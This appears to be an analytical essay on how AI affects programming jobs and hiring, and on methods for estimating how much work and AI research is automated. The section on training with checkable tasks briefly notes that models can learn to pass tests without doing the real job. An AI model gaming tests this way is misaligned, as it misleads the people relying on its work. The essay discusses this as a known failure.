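In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (2026), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that programming shows AI won't cause mass layoffs merely by becoming more capable. They reason that AI is furthest along in software, that companies have adopted it there unusually fast, and that few regulations stand in the way. They conclude that if even software companies have not replaced their engineers, most other professions should be safer. Narayanan and Kapoor divide software work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it. They think AI mainly speeds up the building, and that better models alone won't automate the other two parts.

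Some argue that companies often blame AI for layoffs that have other causes. The payments company Block cited AI when it cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. In one survey, 59% of US hiring managers said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounds better than financial problems.

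Official filings seem to support the view that AI has caused few layoffs. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that report mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only one had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. But companies may be reluctant to blame AI on an official form, and the filings leave out small cuts and jobs that employers never fill.

An occupation can shrink a great deal without layoffs. Suppose 10% of a company's programmers leave each year and it replaces only half of them. After five years it has 23% fewer programmers without dismissing anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI acts mainly through slower hiring and call layoffs the wrong signal to look for. So although the lack of layoffs is good evidence against sudden mass dismissals, it is weak evidence that AI has little effect on the number of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite early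 evidence from California of more layoffs among graduates in jobs exposed to AI.

It is also doubtful whether findings about software apply to other professions. Software has few regulatory barriers, but demand for more software may protect programmers at a level of AI ability that eliminates clerks' jobs, as at the hypothetical insurance company. Evidence from mid-2026 also can't show what much more capable models would do.

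Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, reports that two thirds of the 58 companies in Anthropic's November interview study, *Working with AI*, were hiring less because of AI. Only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

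One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90% after it introduced an AI agent to check documents against its rules. Another decided it didn't need junior analysts because executives could use AI to query its databases themselves, so part of the analysts' work moved to people in another occupation.

The Chinese business site Huxiu reports in *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) that nine companies also reduced outsourcing in areas such as software development, customer service and legal work. Contractors abroad were especially affected, according to Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026). US employment data don't cover these contractors, so the data could understate AI's effect on programming and customer service, which American companies often send abroad.

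Faisal notes that the researchers chose these Anthropic customers for variety rather than to represent the economy. The two-thirds figure is therefore not an estimate for all US employers. Interviewees may also say AI caused decisions they would have made anyway, as Narayanan and Kapoor found with layoffs. But their accounts fit the payroll data, as does the smaller share of juniors that Wilmers and colleagues found among Anthropic's own technical hires.

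### What job counts can show when software gets cheaper

The amount of labour an occupation needs depends on how much of its output customers want and how much each worker produces. Suppose AI lets programmers and claims clerks each produce 25% more per hour. If lower prices lead customers to want 40% more software, programmers' total hours rise by 12% (1.40 / 1.25 = 1.12). If customers want only 5% more claims processing, clerks' hours fall by 16% (1.05 / 1.25 = 0.84). Someone looking only at employment data might conclude that AI had replaced only clerks, even though it raised productivity equally in both jobs.

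Crane and Soto think cheaper software is more likely to increase coder employment in the long run than at first, because businesses need time to develop new products. If so, a fall in hiring now doesn't mean AI will permanently reduce the number of programmers. New software companies may also hire differently from old ones, and ADP's records may miss this because they contain few very small firms.

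A stable job count can hide a large effect of automation. Cash machines took over much of the work of US bank tellers, yet the number of tellers stayed roughly flat from about 1980. Changes in regulation and lower running costs encouraged banks to open more branches, each of which still needed some tellers. Crane and Soto found that teller numbers would have grown dramatically if tellers had kept their share of bank employment.

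Coders' falling share of employment in their industries may be a similar sign, and it is more informative than the continued growth in their numbers. But it can't establish that programming is being automated ahead of clerical work. That would require comparing the labour AI saves per unit of finished work in each occupation, and economists have no good measure of how much useful software companies produce.

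## Why software leads, and what each explanation predicts

Software's lead in AI use and delegation has several plausible causes, and they imply different forecasts. If software leads because a computer can check the work, mathematics should be close behind and laboratory biology should come late. If it leads only because programmers started using AI earlier, the lead should shrink as others catch up. Several causes probably operate at once, so the evidence can at best show which matter most.

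### Training on work that a computer can check

AI companies first train a model to predict text. They then improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the version for verifiable tasks, where a program can do the scoring:

1. The training system gives the model a task, such as fixing a bug.
2. The model produces several attempts.
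3. A checking program scores each attempt 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
4. The training system adjusts the model so that successful attempts become more likely and failed ones less likely, then moves on to another task.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts to fix a bug and two pass the tests. Training then makes the model more likely to do what it did in those two. If all eight fail, the scores don't show what would have worked. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, but a model that succeeds 1% of the time has only an 8% chance. The model therefore needs some ability before this training can help much. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, expect companies to provide that ability by first training models on records of professionals at work.

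Software suits this method because tests take little time to run. *GLM-5* (2026) describes more than 10,000 checkable tasks that the model's developers built from real problem reports and fixes in nine programming languages. With eight attempts at each task, there would be about 80,000 attempts to score. If each check took a minute, 1,000 computers could finish in about 80 minutes. Experts who needed half an hour per attempt would take 40,000 hours in total, or about 20 working years.

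The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* generalizes this into a rule that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Training works best when people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely follows quality, and answers can be ranked from better to worse. A new diet, such as eating only bison and broccoli, is easy to propose but very slow to check, because finding out whether it improves people's health would take years.

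The essay's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. But as the essay notes, benchmarks that are hard to check rarely become popular, so this record provides little evidence about how well AI does on hard-to-check tasks.

Tests also check only part of what makes software good. *CodeMidas* (2026) cites studies in which incorrect programs passed the tests for a task. An AI trained on such tests can learn to pass them without doing the job. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, calls this a common failure and concludes that checking what agents did often limits their training more than raw ability does. Erdil and colleagues point out that it is much harder to score how easy code will be to maintain, or how well an agent has understood a customer who only vaguely knows what they want.

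If checkability drives progress, AI should improve faster at writing code than at the rest of a programmer's job. This fits the company records, in which agents increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. However, slow human review could produce the same pattern.

### Which jobs suit this training

In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) estimated how well reinforcement learning suits each US occupation. They had a language model rate 17,951 O*NET tasks from 1 to 10 on eight features, such as whether a computer can check the result and how cheaply a company could simulate the work. They rescaled each task's average to run from 0 to 100, so a 7 becomes 67. Tasks that need a human body, about 44% of the total, scored zero.

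Computer and mathematical occupations had the highest average score, at 56, but office and administrative work followed at 53 and business and financial work at 50. Construction scored 8. Among individual occupations, data entry keyers (76), proofreaders and payroll clerks scored highest, and no programming occupation was in the top ten.

If suitability for this training alone decided the order, AI would be automating payroll before programming. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink suggest that payroll might not come first because building a training environment has a fixed cost, which is worth paying only if people do enough of the task. Low wages also weaken the case for building one, since an hour saved for a payroll clerk is usually worth less than an hour saved for a software developer.

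Research ranks lower on this index than on ratings of how much time AI can save. When physical tasks are excluded, biochemists, physicists and medical scientists rank high on time savings but low on suitability for AI training, as do writers and editors. AI can help them work faster, but their results are hard to check or simulate.

Two other language models produced nearly the same ranking of occupations. They may share mistaken assumptions, though, and nobody has yet tested whether the index predicts which jobs AI automates.

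Companies are also making more office work checkable. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes a way to automatically build training tasks for agents that operate ordinary programs. Each task needs a checker that returns 0 for the starting state and 1 for the finished state. If the task is to move a meeting to Thursday, the checker might inspect the calendar before and after. A poorly written checker would accept any meeting on Thursday, so a second stage tests whether the checker matches the instruction. Writing such tasks by hand is expensive. If automatic construction works well, software's advantage in training should shrink.

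### Public code and digital work

Programmers have published an enormous amount of code, often with the problem it solved, the history of changes and the tests. Accountants and managers publish far fewer records of how they reached a result. Public code also explains why AI was already helping programmers in the first Copilot trial, published in 2023. Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks can't account for that result, because it became a major stage of training only in 2025.

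Plentiful data should also favour writing and translation, and early chatbots were good at both. But public data may no longer explain software's lead. Erdil and colleagues argue that internet text was enough to teach models language but not to make them reliable agents, and that the scarce input is now realistic training environments. Their company, Mechanize, sells such environments to AI companies, so they have a commercial interest in that conclusion.

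Other employers can create the missing data by recording their staff. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink note that Meta has begun to capture employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to train agents. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), people produce data whenever they do a task, and data from one task can help to automate similar ones. Even slight spillovers of this kind are enough to automate every task in the model eventually, but the process can be slow, and people may keep some tasks for a very long time.

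Software work is also entirely digital. An agent can read files, change them and run the program through typed commands, without a body. This clearly distinguishes programming from nursing or construction, but less clearly from accounting, which people also do on computers. The difference may be that accountants often click through programs made for people, and in METR's 2025 comparison AI was far worse at that than at coding. As AI gets better at using these programs, accounting and similar desk jobs should be automated next, along with computational research. Laboratory research should come later, because it also requires robots to do the physical work.

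### Early adoption and few licensing rules

Programmers are used to trying new tools, and many can install one without approval, whereas a hospital may have to approve an AI system before a nurse can use it. If early adoption explains software's lead in use, the lead should be temporary, and the next occupations should be those whose members take up new tools quickly. Research should then follow software in fields where researchers are keen on AI, whether or not results in those fields are easy to check.

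Early adoption can't directly explain software's lead in capability tests, because the same AI attempts every task in a test. It could explain the lead indirectly if AI companies improve their models at coding to serve the customers they already have.

Licensing has a longer-lasting effect. Anyone may write a program, but only licensed people may prescribe a drug or represent a client in court. If licensing matters most, unlicensed office work should be automated before medicine and law, even where AI is equally good at both. Most research should also be automated early, because few researchers need a licence. Trials on patients would be an exception.

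### What AI companies need themselves

AI companies employ many programmers, and their staff can judge an AI's code better than its legal advice. The companies also benefit directly when AI speeds up their own research, so they have a reason to build coding agents first and agents that do AI research next.

High pay adds to the incentive to automate. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that the heaviest tenth of AI users among its researchers went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day per person in early summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. At $7,000 a day, 250 working days would come to $1.75 million a year. Few employers would spend that much to help a clerk, but it may be worthwhile for a researcher whose ideas improve a product with billions in revenue. Agents that are expensive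 to run should therefore reach highly paid work first.

Software also comes first in the market for training environments. Mechanize is concentrating on software engineering, although its long-term aim is to automate all valuable work. In August, Google proposed a $1.5 billion deal for Mechanize's technology and staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). But the purchases alone don't show whether AI companies buy coding environments because they need programmers, because customers pay for coding agents, or because software is easiest to check.

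### The predictions side by side

| Explanation | Work that should come next | Should research follow software? | What should happen to software's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer can check the work | Mathematics, then rule-based office work | Mathematics soon, AI experiments partly, laboratory biology late | Lasts until companies can score other work cheaply |
| Public examples are plentiful | Writing and translation | Papers and analysis, but not laboratory skills | Shrinks as companies record more kinds of work |
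| The work is already digital | Accounting and other desk jobs | Computational fields only | Shrinks as AI learns to use ordinary programs |
| Programmers adopted AI early | Whatever other keen users do | Yes, in fields that adopt AI quickly | Shrinks in use within a few years |
| Few licensing rules | Unlicensed office work | Yes, apart from work on patients | Lasts over licensed professions |
| AI companies need it | AI research | AI research soon, other sciences later | Lasts while companies put their own needs first |

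Mathematics is the most useful test case. Mathematicians were among the scientists least likely to use Claude Code, and AI companies need few new theorems, so neither early adoption nor the companies' own needs would have predicted early automation of mathematics. Yet AI solved hundreds of open problems in 2026. Checkability predicts this well. Mathematics is also digital, and AI companies like to show off famous proofs, so those factors could also explain the progress. But accounting is digital too, and AI has made no comparable leap there. Epoch AI found faster progress in programming and mathematics, but not clearly elsewhere, which is further evidence for checkability.

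The way AI use has spread at least partly supports the explanation that programmers adopted AI early. OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff caught up with its engineers' use of Codex within months, and people have used Claude for a wider range of tasks over time. But programming's share of tokens on OpenRouter grew rapidly long after programmers had started using AI, so early adoption can't be the whole explanation, and it explains who uses AI better than it explains what AI can do.

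Progress in office work is harder to explain with a strict version of the verifier's law. AI improved quickly on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, although human experts judge the results and much of the work can't be checked automatically. Skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over, or companies may have become better at scoring documents with other AI models and written criteria. Models' progress at designing tests for METR is similar evidence on a much smaller scale. Whether a task can be checked automatically probably affects how soon AI gets good at it more than whether it ever does.

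Within office work, tests don't yet show whether AI is improving faster at payroll work, as the reinforcement-learning index suggests, or at better-paid work such as financial analysis, as the cost of agents suggests. The index also gives mid-level staff higher average scores than entry-level staff, whereas the payroll data show slower hiring of young workers. This mismatch is only weak evidence against the index, which gives everyone in an occupation the same score and so can't capture the simpler tasks that juniors often do.

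Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar distinction in an interview quoted by Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*. He expected AI to do coding from end to end within one or two years, but was less sure about tasks that are hard to verify, such as writing a novel or making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR.

### The case that ordinary work comes before research

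In their 2025 Epoch AI essay, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett reject the idea that AI will automate science first and then everything else. They make an economic argument and an argument about abilities.

US labour productivity grew about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. In the economic part of their argument, Erdil and Barnett attribute about 0.4 percentage points of that, roughly a fifth, to public and private R&D. About half came from giving workers more equipment and other capital. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour, so automating 1% of all labour is equivalent by cost to automating 20% of R&D labour. They conclude that most of AI's value will come from broad automation, and that AI companies would earn more from agents for ordinary office work than from an artificial Nobel laureate.

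This is a strong argument about where automation would create the most value, but a weaker one about which work will be automated first. An AI company can automate its own research first even if the rest of the economy gains more from automating everything else. Erdil and Barnett also accept that fully automating R&D alone would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to economic growth.

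Their second argument is that an AI with all the abilities needed for research could already do most other jobs. Besides citing the list of medical scientists' tasks, they had GPT-4.5 classify the tasks of 12 research occupations. Much of the work required physical presence or complex computer use, not just abstract reasoning.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that automating AI research would by itself cause runaway progress, because researchers need experiments as well as ideas. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is below 1, a shortage of either input eventually limits total output. They cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing.

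If the same figure applied to AI research, and researchers and computing power started out equally important, unlimited AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips could speed up research only about fivefold. That would still be a very large increase, and better algorithms could let the same chips run more experiments. Erdil and Barnett say nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so the size of the limit is unknown.

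### Replies and later forecasts

Patel argues that AI research resembles the part of mathematics that AI does best. Critics point out that AI can prove conjectures but has shown little sign of asking deep questions or founding new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know whether a method makes a model better, not why. An AI that tries many combinations of known ideas could be extremely useful without any new theory.

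The comparison with mathematics is only partly convincing, because AI experiments are slower and harder to judge than proofs. A training method that helps a small model may fail on a large one, and AI is still weaker at choosing which experiments to run on scarce chips.

There is now direct evidence that AI speeds up AI research. Erdil and Barnett did not have this evidence in 2025, when they observed that software had automated much of the programming in research for decades without a dramatic acceleration. Patel cites a November 2026 assessment by METR, made after three months inside Anthropic. METR found that the company's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This is a large effect from partial automation, but the assessment covers only one company and leaves out work that is hard to specify.

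In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) agrees that present models can't simply take over all office work, because they lack basic abilities to learn on the job, but still expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether AI research needs those abilities. It may not, if most of the research consists of experiments with clear scores.

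In a later article with Tamay Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett applied their argument to software. They predicted that AI would take over parts of software engineering earlier than most office work, but the whole profession later than most other office jobs. They expected AI to write most code soon, while engineers moved to planning features, deciding what a product should do and coordinating teams. Compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, had already taken over an earlier form of coding without eliminating programmers. Replacing engineers entirely would require an AI that could do nearly anything a person does at a computer, and by then many other office jobs would be gone.

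The first half of that prediction has held up well so far, but the second half is untested because AI has not fully automated any large white-collar occupation.

Erdil's automation forecast moved about 15 years earlier in 19 months. In an April 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel asked why full automation of remote work should take another 30 years, which would put it around 2055. By November 2026, Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, had a median forecast of 2040 for full automation, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The shift is larger if "full automation" includes more than remote work.

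Erdil still gives only a 10–20% chance over the next three years to a software-only singularity, in which AI improves itself very rapidly with roughly fixed computing power and data. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. For that year, Erdil predicts broader abilities, with AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

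## From usage and test scores to the fraction of work automated

Forecasts of how quickly AI will improve require an estimate of the automated fraction, which is the share of AI research and of other work that AI does without a person. Nobody measures this fraction for the whole economy, so forecasters derive it from usage records, exposure estimates or test scores. Their assumptions can change the estimate more than tenfold.

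### A definition

The automated fraction F of a job, a company or an economy is a weighted sum over its tasks:

F = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

For each task, w is its share of total labour time and a is the share of the task that AI does alone. Suppose programmers spend 30% of their time writing code, 20% testing it and 50% on everything else. If AI alone does 60% of the coding, 25% of the testing and none of the rest, the fraction of work automated, F, is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.23, or 23%.

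The time shares have to date from before AI took over any of the work. If AI did all the coding, a survey of programmers' current working week would give coding a weight of zero, and F would leave out the work that AI had automated. Korinek and colleagues avoid this by fixing their weights in 2024, before language models were widely used. They also weight tasks by pay rather than hours, so an hour of a software developer's work usually counts for more than an hour of a clerk's.

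It can also be unclear whether AI did a task alone. If a programmer spends an hour checking AI-written code that would have taken three hours to write by hand, AI did most of the job but not all of it. A workable rule is to count the hours of human work saved, which here is two out of three.

In January 2026, Anthropic used a formula close to this one, weighting the tasks people bring to Claude by how often Claude succeeds and how much each task matters in the job. But Claude's success rate on those tasks doesn't show how many similar tasks people still do themselves.

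### What a usage share can show

A hypothetical economy has 40,000 hours of work a week. Software accounts for 4% of them, or 1,600 hours, which is close to the share of US employees in computer and mathematical occupations. AI does 1,000 hours of the work, and 35% of those hours are software, matching software's share of usage on the Claude chatbot in February 2026. AI therefore does 350 of the 1,600 software hours (21.9%) and 650 of the other 38,400 (1.7%), so software is about 13 times as automated as the rest.

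Changing the amount of work AI does, or software's share of it, gives very different results:

| Hours AI does | Software's share of them | Software automated | Other work automated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35% | 21.9% | 1.7% | 13 |
| 100 | 35% | 2.2% | 0.17% | 13 |
| 1,000 | 4.2% (programming on ChatGPT in 2025) | 2.6% | 2.5% | About 1 |

The ratio is the same in the first two rows because the total cancels out. If u is software's share of AI's work and s is its share of all work, the ratio is u/(1 − u) divided by s/(1 − s). A usage share can therefore be evidence about which work is more automated, but not about how much of the work is automated. The 35% figure alone is consistent with AI doing a fifth of all software work or a fiftieth.

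Even the ratio is right only if the provider's customers are representative of everyone who uses AI for work. If a service like Claude did 100 of the 1,000 hours and a service like ChatGPT did the other 900, software would make up 7.3% of AI's work and the ratio would be 1.9. Calculating a proper average would require each company's share of the work AI does, which the companies don't publish.

The categories should also match, and only use for work should count, but the 4.2% covers programming alone and includes personal use. Correcting either mismatch, as in the earlier comparisons with US employment, raises the ratio from about 1 to about 3.

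Another assumption is that every session replaces the same number of working hours. If coding sessions replaced two hours of work on average and other sessions replaced one, the ratio would rise from 13 to 26. Coding agents now take on jobs lasting many hours, so counting sessions probably understates software's lead.

Counting only finished work could lower the ratio instead. If people threw away half of AI's code but used all its other output, the ratio would fall from 13 to about 6.5. Failures matter outside software too. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that the company halved its forecasts after analysing how often Claude fails in real use.

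Anthropic now records whether people use Claude for work, how much Claude does by itself and whether it succeeds. These records should help correct the ratio for Claude's own customers, but they can't supply the missing total because they don't include hours of work done without AI.

### From a time horizon to a fraction

A time horizon is also hard to convert into a fraction of work automated, because it measures how long a task AI can complete, not how much of a person's work consists of tasks that short. Suppose a researcher's 40-hour week contains 90 ten-minute tasks and one 25-hour task. An AI that can do any task up to two hours long could do 99% of the tasks but only 37.5% of the hours. The same AI could do all the work of a colleague whose week consists of one-hour tasks.

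The conversion also depends on how reliable the AI has to be. The hypothetical agent used earlier to explain METR's method succeeds half the time on four-hour tasks and 80% of the time on one-hour tasks. On the same curve, it reaches 99% only on tasks of about two and a half minutes. A 50% success rate may be good enough for an experiment that can be rerun, but 99% may be too low for a change to a payment system. There is no dataset of how reliable the AI must be at each task in an occupation.

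Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tries to estimate the automated share of AI research, which "is not observed". The paper assumes that an AI can do all tasks up to its time horizon and none that are longer, so the automated share is the share of research hours spent on tasks up to that length.

For the longer tasks, Tadepalli assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the total hours of work in tasks longer than a given length fall by the same proportion each time that length doubles. An estimate from 96 tasks that METR timed implies that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. The paper's range for the underlying parameter implies a share between 30% and 73%.

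Five doublings would take about 18 months at the pace METR measured in November, and the work left to people would then fall to about 1% of its starting amount on the central estimate, but only to 16% at the cautious end of the range. The method estimates the rate of change but not the starting level. If people still did 80% of AI research at the beginning, they would do about 0.9% of it at the end on the central estimate and 13% on the cautious one.

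METR's tasks are mostly short and self-contained, so they may be a poor guide to how researchers spend their time. If researchers spend more of their hours on long projects than the sample suggests, automation would be slower than the central estimate.

The reliability required of AI affects estimates of how much work is automated more than estimates of how fast that share grows. METR's original study found the same doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete at 50% and 80% reliability, so under a stricter standard automation would come later but progress at the same rate. Converting test scores to a fraction of work automated estimates how much work AI could do, regardless of whether companies let it.

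### Measuring automation inside an AI company

An index in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* comes closest to a published figure for the fraction of AI research that is automated. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-research tasks from internal work records, messages and documents dated July 2026, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated it on Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale. Anthropic then weighted the categories by staff time, according to Tadepalli.

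Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading the work corresponds to level 4, where AI does most of a task and a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes level 3 as AI doing large pieces under close direction while people make the decisions and fit the pieces together. None of the work was at level 5, where AI needs no person.

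The levels don't convert directly into F, the fraction of work automated. On the strictest reading, F is zero, because no category ran without people. Suppose instead that 26% of the work is at level 4 and 64% at level 3. If AI does 90% of the level 4 work and half of the level 3 work, F is about 55%. If it does 70% and 20% respectively, F is 31%.

If the index's weights reflect how staff spent their time in July 2026, work that AI had already taken over counts for little, and the index understates how much AI has automated since the time when people did all the work. Claude may also be a poor judge of its own contribution. And without a similar index for accounting or sales, the 26% doesn't show how far ahead of them AI research is.

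OpenAI publishes a different measure. Its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, as Pistillo and colleagues report. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, AI would be doing 85% of the research. That assumption is very generous, for the same reasons that apply to Anthropic's agent hours.

Better access to company data would help but might not answer the question. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on an unusual amount of internal information, but much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't evaluate it.

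Two publications propose better measurements. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that companies track how researchers divide their time and how much of the research budget goes to capital rather than staff. For ordinary jobs, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* proposes choosing tasks that people regularly do at work and retesting AI on them as it improves. If researchers chose those tasks at random and weighted them by the hours workers spend on them, the results would show how much of a job AI could do. Researchers would still need to find out how often employers let AI do that work.

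### Why a large fraction can bring a small speed-up

If coding is 30% of a job and AI makes it ten times faster, coding shrinks to 3% of the original time while the other 70% stays the same. The whole job then takes 73% as long, so it becomes about 1.37 times faster. Even instant coding would make it only 1.43 times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first applied to computers:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

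Here p is the share of time that the faster part used to take, and s is how many times faster it becomes. Slow code review is one reason the remaining 70% is hard to shrink.

Pistillo and colleagues apply the law to AI research and point out that each further step of automation brings a larger gain than the last. If AI did its part instantly, automating half of the research would make it twice as fast, automating 90% ten times as fast, and automating 99% a hundred times as fast. An error of a few percentage points in F therefore changes the estimated speedup only slightly when F is low, but greatly when F is close to 100%.

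Amdahl's law assumes that the job always needs the same mix of tasks, but a researcher who could get code written with little effort might run many more experiments and spend less time choosing among them. Tadepalli's model allows for this with an elasticity of substitution, σ. With unlimited AI labour on the automated fraction F of tasks, research can speed up by a factor of at most (1 − F) raised to the power −1/(1 − σ). When σ is zero, this is the same limit as Amdahl's law. At the paper's central value of 0.61, the limit is 2.5 instead of 1.43 when 30% of the work is automated, and about 370 instead of 10 when 90% is automated. Estimates of σ vary widely, so two forecasters could agree on the automated fraction and still disagree greatly about its effect.

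The effect of automation also depends on how it is spread across projects, which an average doesn't show. If Claude led 26% of the work in every project at Anthropic and did that part instantly, each project would be at most 1.35 times faster. If it instead led all of the work in 26% of the projects, those projects could run with little delay from people. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a company-wide share could conceal lines of research in which AI leads every task.

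The tasks that now hold research back may not do so for long. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test of deciding what to do next at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, find no empirical data on which tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow progress.

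### How models of AI progress choose their fractions

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, ties the fraction of work automated to effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the quality of the algorithms. Davidson estimated how much effective compute would have to increase to go from an AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to one that could readily do all of them. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, his model predicted that going from 20% to 100% would take about three years.

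The time between 20% and full automation depends largely on the size of that compute gap. If full automation needed 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, and effective compute grew tenfold a year, the step would take four years. If it needed only 100 times as much, the step would take two. Nobody can measure the gap before someone has trained an AI capable of full automation. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains that Davidson's main simulation uses a best guess for each input.

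The lower end is easier to check against economic data. World output was roughly $100 trillion a year when Davidson wrote, and about half of it paid for labour. An AI that could readily add $500 billion a year would therefore correspond to about 1% of the work. But Davidson's fractions describe what AI could readily do, which may be much more than it actually does.

Tadepalli uses time horizons to model the growth of the automated share and study whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or researchers. AI would have to improve fast enough in two ways, by taking over more research tasks and by getting more done with the same computing power on the tasks it already does. The paper expresses each kind of progress as a return on research effort, which has to exceed 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but both 95% intervals include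 values below 1.

Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli says this figure is not a probability. Learning the true rate of progress in efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. On this model, measuring efficiency better would be more useful than measuring the automated share better. But the model leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could slow research even if both conditions held.

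Other models simply assume the fractions, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues did in their simulation of explosive growth.

Korinek and colleagues build up the fraction for the whole economy from three numbers: the share of tasks that AI affects, the share of instances of those tasks that people do with AI, and the share of those instances that AI does outright. Multiplying them gives the automated fraction:

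| Date and scenario | Tasks AI affects | Instances done with AI | Of those, automated | Automated fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 14% | 10% | 50–90%, depending on the scenario | 0.7–1.3% |
| 2030, modest change | 20% | 20% | 50% | 2% |
| 2030, substantial change | 30% | 40% | 75% | 9% |
| 2030, extreme change | 50% | 60% | 90% | 27% |

The data only loosely constrain the 2026 row. The 14% is Anthropic's observed exposure averaged over all occupations, so it depends on what people use Claude for. The 10% is based on a US Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms used AI in late 2025, or 32% when weighted by employment. The paper uses a lower figure because firms that use AI use it for only some of their work. That is reasonable, but using 5% or 20% instead would halve or double the result. The 2030 figures are assumptions, and the paper gives no probabilities for them.

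The model also treats all cognitive work as one group, so it can't show whether software is ahead of accounting. Observed exposure averages 22% across cognitive occupations and 33% in computer and mathematical ones. If workers in both groups used AI for 10% of their exposed work, AI would be used in 2.2% of cognitive work and 3.3% of computer and mathematical work. If computer and mathematical workers used it for half of their exposed work, their figure would be 16.5%. The survey's share of firms using AI can't show whether 10% or half is closer to the actual rate.
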